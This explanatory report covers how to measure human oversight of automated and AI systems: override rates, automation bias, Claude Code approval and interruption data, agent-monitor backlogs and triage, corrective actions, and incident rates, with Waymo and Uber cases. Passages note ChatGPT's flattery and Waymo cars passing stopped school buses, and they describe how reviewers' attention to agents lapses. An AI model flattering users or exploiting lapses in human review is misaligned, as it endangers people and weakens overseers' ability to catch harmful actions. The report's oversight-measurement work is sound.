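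The Boston primary-care study behind the 96%, *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003), shows why an evaluator must judge the alert and the decision to override it separately. Reviewers considered 36.5% of the alerts inappropriate but, according to van der Sijs, agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. A doctor can be right to prescribe two drugs together even when the alert correctly identifies an interaction, because the patient may need both. Poly and colleagues appear to have confused the two judgements, because they list 63.5% of this study's overrides as appropriate, which is exactly 100% minus the 36.5% of alerts judged inappropriate.

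The Boston researchers also looked for harm and found 3 adverse drug events among 122 alerts that doctors had overridden and none among 67 that they had followed. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a study of this size could not have detected even a doubling of the risk.

Most adjudication studies examine only overrides, which is not enough to calculate either the catch rate or the wrongful-rejection rate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care, of which prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Even if that share held for all of the roughly 14,900 overrides, both rates would depend on how many of the accepted alerts were valid. If all of them were, prescribers caught 100% of needless alerts and wrongly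 rejected 32% of valid ones. If only half were, they caught 67% and wrongly rejected 49%. Reviewing a few hundred accepted alerts would have narrowed these estimates.

Software can also log an override when the clinician has acted on the alert, for example by keeping two interacting drugs but ordering a blood test. In a survey by Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (2009), 63% of clinicians said that in the previous month an alert had led them to do something other than stop or change the prescription.

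Override data are even scarcer for newer AI systems. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies that compared AI decision support with ordinary care. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it. Without those figures, readers of a trial that found no benefit can't tell whether the AI gave bad advice or clinicians ignored good advice. The search ended in June 2025, so it missed any later trials.

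### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output even when available information shows it is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, and algorithm aversion raises the wrongful-rejection rate. One team can show both, on different kinds of cases.

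*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on automation bias and algorithm aversion. Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, while accountability for the decision reduces it. People are less averse to using an algorithm's output when they have some control over it.

Their own study used an accident that worked much like a seeded-error test. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children involved. Staff decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a mandatory screen-in, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

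The county later discovered that some database queries had mistakenly returned zeros, so the tool had displayed wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff screened in 66% of all calls marked as mandatory and 57% of those wrongly marked. They therefore overrode 34% of all marks and 43% of the wrong ones. The override rate for correct marks must be a little below 34%, and would be about 32% if a fifth of the marks were wrong. Staff distinguished wrong marks from correct ones, though not sharply.

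Staff did better when the tool understated the risk. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When investigators visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose risk had been understated and 15% of the others. This form of outcome follow-up supports the staff's judgement. But nobody visited the families whose calls were screened out, so we can't tell from the study how many children the staff missed.

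In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the score the model should have produced, and even that score could be wrong about a child. Staff were also supposed to weigh the score against what the caller said and whether someone had recently investigated the family. Overriding a correctly calculated score was often legitimate, so the 32% is not strictly a wrongful-rejection rate.

Staff may have judged each call mainly on its own facts, which would have protected them from a faulty score even if they did not notice the error. They had not ignored the tool altogether, because the screen-in rate for calls that qualified for the mandatory mark rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. Some of that rise may come from the extra effort of getting a supervisor's approval.

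In either case, staff needed information other than the score. They heard the call, had learned the job before the tool existed, and could open the original records, where the correct values were still visible. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. A county could test this by comparing how staff hired before and after August 2016 respond to closed cases with deliberately altered scores. Altering scores on live calls would be unethical.

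### Approving and interrupting AI agents

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before each action. Users can switch on automatic approval and then interrupt the agent if it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' habits change with experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
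| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced Claude users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same data as showing that these users don't intervene much more often. The share of turns in which they intervene rises by 4 percentage points, which is small for any one turn but nearly doubles the rate. A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

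The explanation is plausible, but the groups differ in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approving each action. The groups also contain different kinds of people. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026 and included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would have given up long before reaching 750 sessions.

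An interruption is also weak evidence that the agent made a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude assigned these reasons, and the researchers could not check the underlying conversations by hand because of privacy rules.

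Neither rate measures how many harmful actions users let through. The post also doesn't report how often users refuse an action when Claude asks for permission, which would be the closest equivalent to a doctor's rejection of an alert. The evidence comes from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software. People can run code to see whether it works, but someone supervising an agent that drafts contracts has no such test.

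Anthropic uses these data to argue that regulators should not require human approval of every action. The company would benefit commercially from that outcome, but the argument is worth considering because a person who has approved 100 requests may not read the next one. A seeded-error test could settle the question. In a sealed copy of a project, the agent would occasionally propose something harmful, such as deleting a folder it had no reason to touch. Researchers would randomly assign users either to approve each action or to monitor the agent with automatic approval on, then compare how many of the harmful actions each group stopped in time.

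### Comparing groups of users

Override rates can differ widely between groups of users. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 4% in emergency medicine, 14% for hospital inpatients, 52% in family and internal medicine and 57% in rheumatology.

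Rheumatologists' override rate may reflect their patients' medication history rather than a need for retraining. In the same data, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had previously had a painkiller of this type. The published counts imply a rate of only 4% (37 of 949) for all other patients. Rheumatologists treat people with long-term joint pain, many of whom have probably taken these drugs for years. To compare the specialties fairly, an evaluator would separate patients who had taken these drugs before from those who had not.

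A patient's earlier use of a drug has a similar effect on other drug alerts. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. A patient's tolerance of a drug is often a good reason to continue it, but some harms, such as kidney damage, build up slowly.

Evaluators should split the override rate by the user's experience, the type of case, the time of day and the group the decisions affect. If officials override a benefits program's refusals more readily for some applicants than others, they may create a disparity that was not in the program's output. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked for this in Allegheny County. Among calls that qualified for the mandatory mark, screen-in rates rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. The rates showed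 no clear link with neighbourhood poverty.

The 4% for emergency medicine rests on only 3 overrides of 75 alerts, so its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 11%.

### When the override rate falls

Suppose Team A's override rate drops from 10% to 5% over a year. The table shows three ways this could happen, with invented numbers for 1,000 recommendations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Correct ones rejected | Final errors |
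|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| The model has improved | 36 | 29 | 21 | 28 |
| Reviewers trust it more and object only when they are sure | 100 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Reviewers read only half of the recommendations | 100 | 40 | 10 | 70 |

Every row except the first has 50 overrides, but errors have fallen in one of these rows and risen by at least half in the other two. In a real example from Anthropic, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the model having improved, but Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff may have become better at giving instructions.

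An adjudicated sample separates the first explanation from the others, because it shows how many recommendations were wrong. It is harder to distinguish trust from inattention, since both lower the catch rate. Logs of how long reviewers spend on each case and whether they open the underlying records can help. If the median review has shrunk from 90 seconds to 8, reviewers are probably not weighing the evidence in many cases. If they still read everything but let doubtful cases through, the remedy is to show them errors they accepted.

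The explanations can also follow one another. As a model improves, reviewers see fewer errors and have less reason to look for them, so the catch rate may fall just as the remaining errors become harder to spot. Repeating a seeded-error test every few months, with new errors of similar difficulty, would reveal the decline before an incident does.

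## Unreviewed incidents and the closure of corrective actions

A pharmacist's near-miss report can help the next patient only after someone reads it and changes something. When a pharmacist corrects a tenfold overdose in an AI-drafted prescription and reports it, the report must still go through five steps, and it can stall at any of them.

1. **Triage.** A safety officer reads the report the same day and gives it high priority, because the dose could have killed someone.
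2. **Review.** A second pharmacist and an engineer find that the software turned "1.0 mg" into "10 mg".
3. **Assignment.** The hospital gives the pharmacy's software manager 30 days to block any dose above a set maximum.
4. **Completion.** The block goes live on day 26, and the manager closes the action.
5. **Effectiveness check.** Three months later, someone counts how many tenfold doses the software drafted and how many got past the block.

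| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Share reviewed | Reports with a completed review, divided by all reports received in the period |
| Age of the oldest open case | Time since the arrival of the oldest report that still lacks a completed review |
| Share of actions closed on time | Actions completed by their original due date, divided by all actions due in the period |
| Share verified as effective | Actions that passed a check agreed in advance, divided by all completed actions old enough to check |
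| Recurrence rate | Later events on the same failure pathway, divided by the amount of use since the action |

The choice of denominator matters most for the share of actions verified as effective. Suppose a hospital had 50 actions due this year and completed 45, 40 of them on time. Staff checked 12 of the 45 and found that 9 had worked. The hospital could report that 75% of its actions were effective (9 of 12), but it has verified the effectiveness of only 20% (9 of 45). The 33 unchecked actions may also have worked. Measuring on-time closure against original due dates prevents a manager from reaching 100% by extending every deadline.

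### How a backlog grows

A company's monitors flag 40 agent runs a day, and its staff can review 30. The backlog grows by 10 flags a day and reaches 300 after 30 days. If staff review flags in the order they arrive, a new flag then waits 10 days (300 ÷ 30). After 90 days, the backlog is 900 and the wait is 30 days.

Over the two months, the share reviewed stays at 75%, but the age of the oldest open case rises from about 7 days to 22. A manager who looked only at the share reviewed would think the situation was stable.

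Raising review capacity to 40 flags a day stops the backlog from growing but leaves the 300 flags in place, so every new flag still waits 7.5 days. At 50 a day, staff clear the backlog in 30 days. Reviewing the newest flags first would make the average wait for reviewed flags look short, but just as many flags would go unread.

A team can also shrink its backlog by closing old cases in bulk. This is sometimes sensible, such as when 200 flags come from one faulty monitor, but the team should label those cases "closed unread" in the register and not count them as reviewed.

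### Triage and the low-priority pile

When staff can't read everything promptly, they should start with the cases that have the highest scores for actual or potential harm.

Suppose 4 of the 40 daily flags are urgent. Staff read those the same day, which leaves 26 reviews for the other 36 flags. The backlog still grows by 10 a day because triage adds no capacity, but it now consists entirely of low-priority cases. After 30 days the backlog is 300, and a new low-priority flag waits about 11.5 days (300 ÷ 26).

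Triage has a weakness because someone sets each case's priority before anyone has investigated it. A flag that reads "agent retried a command" might be a harmless glitch or the only trace of a break-in. Staff should reserve a few reviews a day for randomly chosen low-priority cases. Two a day gives a monthly sample of 60 from 1,080 low-priority cases. If 3 of the 60 turn out to be serious, the estimate for all 1,080 is 54 serious cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 150. Staff treated 120 cases as urgent that month, so even 11 serious cases among the low-priority ones would be a reason to revise the triage rule.

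Reading low-priority cases also helps staff notice failures that, like the Grok images, are serious only in number.

### Uber's test cars in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but cannot penalise anyone, examined the company's safety practices as well as the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) is still one of the most thorough public investigations of an automated system.

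The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to step in. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also named three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

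Uber had earlier incidents to learn from. Its records listed 37 crashes and other incidents involving test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car, 25 times from behind. The repeated rear-end collisions might mean that the cars were braking when the drivers behind did not expect it, a fault worth investigating. A reviewer who asked only who was at fault could have closed most of the 33 incidents in minutes without considering this.

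Even a careful review of the 37 incidents might not have prevented the death, since few of them resembled it. Uber is more open to criticism for how it supervised its operators. Managers could watch recordings of operators in the cars but rarely did, and Uber had removed the second person who used to ride along. Reviewing a random sample of the recordings would have taken little effort and could have shown whether operators were looking at their phones.

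Nobody outside Uber was reviewing its record either. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice and that the state had not collected any information from companies to monitor safety. In a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, the NTSB said that risk-management requirements were needed for testing on public roads.

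### Strong and weak corrective actions

Once reviewers know what went wrong, they tend to choose the easiest remedy. To counter this, *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), a guide from the US National Patient Safety Foundation, ranks actions as stronger, intermediate or weaker. Stronger actions change equipment or processes so that the error is hard to make. Weaker ones, such as training, warnings and new policies, rely on people to remember and pay attention. The guide recommends at least one stronger or intermediate action from each review.

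RCA2 was written for hospitals, so placing AI remedies on its scale takes some judgement.

| Action | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining staff | Weak | People forget, and new staff arrive |
| Editing a prompt | Usually weak | RCA2 ranks software changes as intermediate, but a prompt is closer to a written policy, because the model may not follow it |
| Adding a regression test, which repeats a past failure on each new version | Intermediate if a failed test blocks the release, weak if it only sends a warning | It catches the return of a known fault but does not repair anything |
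| Restricting use | Strong if software enforces the limit, weak if a memo announces it | The system cannot fail where it does not run |
| Withdrawal | Strong | It removes the hazard, along with the system's benefits |

By this ranking, the retraining after Kenwood was a weak action. Weak actions can still be the right ones to take first, but it is a mistake to close the case after taking only those. Changing a prompt takes minutes, and OpenAI did so to reduce ChatGPT's flattery while it prepared to restore the earlier model.

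The ranking is based more on engineering experience than on trials, and a strong action can still fail to address the problem. For example, a dose limit that covers tablets but not infusions is a technical block, but it would not protect a patient on a drip.

### Closure and effectiveness

Recording that a corrective action is closed is much easier than showing that it worked. The person who did the work can confirm closure the same day, but showing that the failure has stopped or become rarer takes time and often needs data from someone else.

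A useful check begins before the fix, when the team writes down what it will count, for how long, and what result would mean the fix had failed. Repeating the original case is a good first test, but the team should also try variations, since a fix can be too narrow. The team then has to watch what happens in use.

A period without incidents is weak evidence that a fix worked if incidents were already rare. If a fault caused two incidents a month on average, there is about a 14% chance of a month with none even if the fix did nothing. The chance of two such months in a row is about 2%. Teams also tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better without the fix.

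The check must also examine each failure pathway separately, because a fix may have worked on the pathway it targeted even if the same harm continues through another.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, completed a recall on every affected car, and its cars went on passing stopped school buses.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with nobody inside to take over stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, then drove around it while students were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records the investigation the agency opened on 17 October after a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

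Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed not to block priority vehicles, including buses. A version dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Engineers found the fault in October, and Waymo updated all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It decided on a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, 23 days after completing the corrective action.

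In Austin, Texas, every school bus has cameras that record passing vehicles. On 20 November, the school district wrote to Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed buses 19 times that school year. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five of those violations came after Waymo said, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. These five violations are weak evidence that the updates didn't work, because some cars did not receive them until 17 November.

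Later violations are harder to excuse because they came after Waymo filed the recall. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates four of them to 11, 13 and 19 December 2025 and 12 January 2026, the first a day after the filing. Waymo had also brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses in early December, and the district counted another two or three violations after the test.

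The reported totals vary slightly. FOX 7 Austin and School Transportation News both give 24 violations in Austin by mid-January, while *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 at the end of the month. For Atlanta, Blad reports nine since May 2025, but a November 2026 Reuters report still gives six. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 Austin recordings, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. None of the incidents involved a collision.

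#### A different failure with the same result

The 12 January violation happened in a different way from the failure Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from video and other evidence. The software correctly stopped the car for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, acting as a human safeguard, answered "No", which overrode the stop, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

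Other evidence suggests that the recall covered only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the faulty software, all between 25 September and 14 November, whereas Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Atlanta's count goes back to May, before the faulty version existed. The update may have fixed the fault it was written for, but finding out whether children were safer required counting violations from all causes.

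#### The restriction Waymo refused

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused and said that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and did better around buses than human drivers.

The comparison with human drivers deserves some weight, because five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January, and people who can't get a robotaxi may travel with a driver who does the same. An assistant police chief for the district said that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation, but this is a poor benchmark for Waymo because its fleet meets far more buses than one car owner does. Still, a temporary restriction seems reasonable once violations continue after a fix and nobody has explained why.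 It could have been narrower than the district's request, for example by keeping the cars off streets with bus stops.

Waymo restricted its cars in 2026 after some of them entered closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's recall record shows that Waymo stopped freeway driving while it looked for the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred the company from freeways over a series of construction-zone incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then halted freeway driving across the country and filed another recall. On 20 November, it was still developing the remedy. It is unclear how many of the incidents came after the June update, but the nine days between the start of that update and the first return to freeways left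 little time to check the software.

#### The federal investigations

The NTSB opened its school-bus investigation on 23 January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it was expected to take 12 to 14 months. The board, which can only make recommendations, had not announced a probable cause by late November.

NHTSA can order a recall. Its first investigation into Waymo's school bus incidents ended in a second, a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles, which it opened on 6 November 2026 and announced three days later. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number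 of incidents is not public, and NHTSA has not yet made a finding.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Both statements can be true, but neither shows whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period after the fix lasted nearly a year. In an invented example with 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the 36 school weeks that followed, most incidents would come after the fix even though the weekly number fell by more than 60%. A proper comparison requires knowing how often each car encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked Waymo to report in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

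An absence of citations is also weaker evidence than an absence of violations. A citation usually requires a camera or a police officer, and few school buses run in the summer. The first event that Waymo later traced to the faulty software led to no citation; the company found it through its own monitoring. Waymo could answer the question much better by publishing the results of that monitoring since November 2025, along with the number of bus encounters.

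### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

A medical-device recall in the United States can also be a software update that leaves the device in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices and found that companies had recalled 40 of them (5.8%) a total of 113 times, mainly because of software problems.

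About 43% of the recalls in Lee and colleagues' study came within a year of authorisation. They connect this with devices that reached the market without clinical validation (tests of how well they work on patients). That is plausible, since an early recall can mean that testing should have caught the fault. But many of the devices were new and had had little time for later recalls, so the early share looks larger than it will eventually be.

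Publicly traded companies made a little over half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, but they may also sell more units and have larger departments looking for faults.

Both studies found about three recalls for each recalled device. Some of the repeat recalls may have followed failed fixes, but a device can also have several unrelated faults, and one fault can lead to separate recalls of different versions. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to compare the stated cause of each recall with the remedy in the previous one.

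The FDA's own records are of limited help with this. Its recall rules provide for "effectiveness checks", but these are meant to confirm that customers received the recall notice and acted on it, so a hospital that installed a faulty update on time would pass.

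## Turning incident counts into rates

Most published figures on AI incidents are counts. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. A rise of 55% is too large to be chance if the incidents were independent of one another. But it does not show that AI systems became less safe, because the count is a product of three factors:

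recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents recorded

Any of these invented changes would produce roughly the same rise.

| What happened | Use | Incidents per unit of use | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems failed more often | Same | × 1.55 | Same |
| People used AI more | × 1.55 | Same | Same |
| Reporting improved | Same | Same | × 1.55 |
| Use tripled, systems became safer and reporting fell behind | × 3 | × 0.65 | × 0.8 |

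The OECD's monitor also shows growth, with 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026. This is weak confirmation because both collections depend on press reports, so more media interest in AI would raise both counts.

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the lack of data on how often AI is used the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. In hiring, for example, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI influences. He is too optimistic about vehicles, which he treats as the exception because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, compared driverless cars with human drivers, it could calculate rates only for Waymo. No national rule requires companies to report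 their mileage, and the other companies publish little or none (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

### Choosing a unit of exposure

Most systems offer several ways to measure exposure.

| System | Possible unit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Messages | Harm that builds up over months is lost among thousands of harmless messages |
| Chat service | Active users per month | Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to the chatbot every night |
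| AI agent | Runs | A run can last a minute or a day |
| AI agent | Actions that change or delete something | The log has to sort actions by type |
| Hospital tool | Patient stays | A stay in which the tool played no part counts the same as one in which it decided the treatment |
| Vehicle | Miles | A mile on an empty road counts the same as a mile past a school |
| Vehicle | Encounters with a particular hazard, such as a stopped school bus | The car may not count a hazard it fails to recognise |

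Santoro compares three units for hospital incident rates: every output a model generates, every recommendation a clinician responds to, and every patient encounter in which a model is active. Suppose a hospital records two harmful incidents in a month with 500,000 risk scores, 4,000 recommendations that clinicians responded to, and 2,000 patient encounters. The rate is 4 per million scores, 5 per 10,000 recommendations, or 1 per 1,000 encounters. If the vendor then recalculates scores every 15 minutes instead of every hour, the first rate falls by three-quarters, although patients are no safer. Recommendations are the best unit for judging how clinicians and the model work together, but Santoro notes that most electronic records don't log them separately.

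A rate can also fall because the mix of use has changed. Suppose an agent causes 1 incident per 10,000 simple runs and 9 per 10,000 difficult ones. In the first year it does 50,000 of each, with 50 incidents. In the second it does 180,000 simple runs and 20,000 difficult ones, with 36 incidents. The overall rate has dropped from 50 to 18 per 100,000 runs, but the agent is as likely as before to cause an incident on each kind of task. Evaluators should therefore calculate separate rates for different tasks. Santoro similarly argues for breaking down rates for patients by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

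### How uncertain a rate is

Suppose a vendor learns of 4 harmful errors by its AI scribe in 100,000 appointments. The rate is 4 per 100,000, but another 100,000 appointments with the same software might easily produce 2 errors or 7. The Poisson distribution describes this variation for rare, independent events. The exact 95% interval for a count of 4 runs from 1.1 to 10.2, because there would be a 2.5% chance of 4 or more errors if the expected number were 1.1, and the same chance of 4 or fewer if it were 10.2.

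| Incidents counted | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing the interval by the exposure gives the interval for the rate, here 1.1 to 10.2 per 100,000 appointments. The width depends on the number of incidents, so a rate based on only one or two incidents is imprecise even when the exposure is very large.

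Incidents often come in clusters, which makes the Poisson interval too narrow. Suppose 20 errors came from four faulty updates that caused five errors each. The vendor has observed only four independent events, so the interval should be about 5 to 51 errors instead of 12 to 31. The vendor can count faulty updates instead of errors and separately report how many errors each update caused. The interval also covers only chance variation, so it doesn't account for unreported errors.

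### What zero incidents can prove

If each case has a probability *p* of an incident, the chance of *n* cases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* equals 3/*n*. So after zero incidents in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A scribe with no known harmful errors in 50,000 appointments could still have a true rate of 6 per 100,000, which is worse than the 4 per 100,000 in the earlier example.

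The best-known application is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take about 12 and a half years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because it requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

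Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, so the fleet has probably passed 275 million by now. But that distance is enough only if no one died in a crash involving the fleet. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

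The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo changes its software often. The version that drove around stopped school buses was in wide use for only about nine weeks, so most of the company's miles provide little evidence about it.

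### Before and after a fix

The vendor repairs its scribe, and the next 50,000 appointments produce one harmful error. The rate has fallen from 4 to 2 per 100,000. To see whether the fix deserves the credit, assume that it did nothing. Each of the five errors then had a one-in-three chance of falling in the second period, because that period contains a third of the appointments. The chance that at most one of them did is:

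(2/3)⁵ + 5 × (1/3) × (2/3)⁴ = 32/243 + 80/243 = 46%

If the fix were useless, a result at least this good would still occur almost half the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.01 to 5, so the data are consistent with anything from a 99% reduction in the error rate to a fivefold increase. Even zero errors in the second period would have been weak evidence, because if nothing had changed, the chance that all four errors fell in the first period would be (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. The vendor would need about 112,000 appointments without an error after the fix to bring that probability down to 5%.

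The vendor would need about 54 errors in total, or roughly 900,000 appointments in each period, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the error rate at the 5% significance level. Few organisations can wait that long, and none should want 54 patients to be harmed before they have an answer. It is usually better to count a more frequent event on the same failure pathway, such as errors that doctors catch before signing the note.

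### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's own researchers produced the latest peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than among human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

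Waymo updates the comparison on its website. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) and Quartz (2026) describe an earlier update, based on 220 million miles, as peer-reviewed. Reviewers have approved the method, but Waymo does not claim on the website that they have checked each new set of results.

Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check, though their study is still a preprint. They used crash reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal rule.

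| | Kusano and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Status | Peer-reviewed, by Waymo staff | Independent preprint | Company update |
| Crashes that a person would report to police | – | 68% lower (60% to 75%) | – |
| Crashes with an injury | 96% lower at intersections (87% to 99%) | 81% lower (68% to 89%) | 82% lower |
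| Crashes with a serious injury or death | – | – | 95% lower |

The 95% figure is based on only about 3 serious crashes, as implied by the published percentages, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. A Poisson interval for 3 events gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two serious cases were missing from the count for this reason, the reduction would be about 91%.

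#### Matching the roads and the reports

Driverless cars and human drivers differ in where they drive and in which of their crashes are recorded. Waymo's comparison of the two excludes freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Companies that operate self-driving cars have had to report even minor crashes, whereas human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, its cars' reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%.

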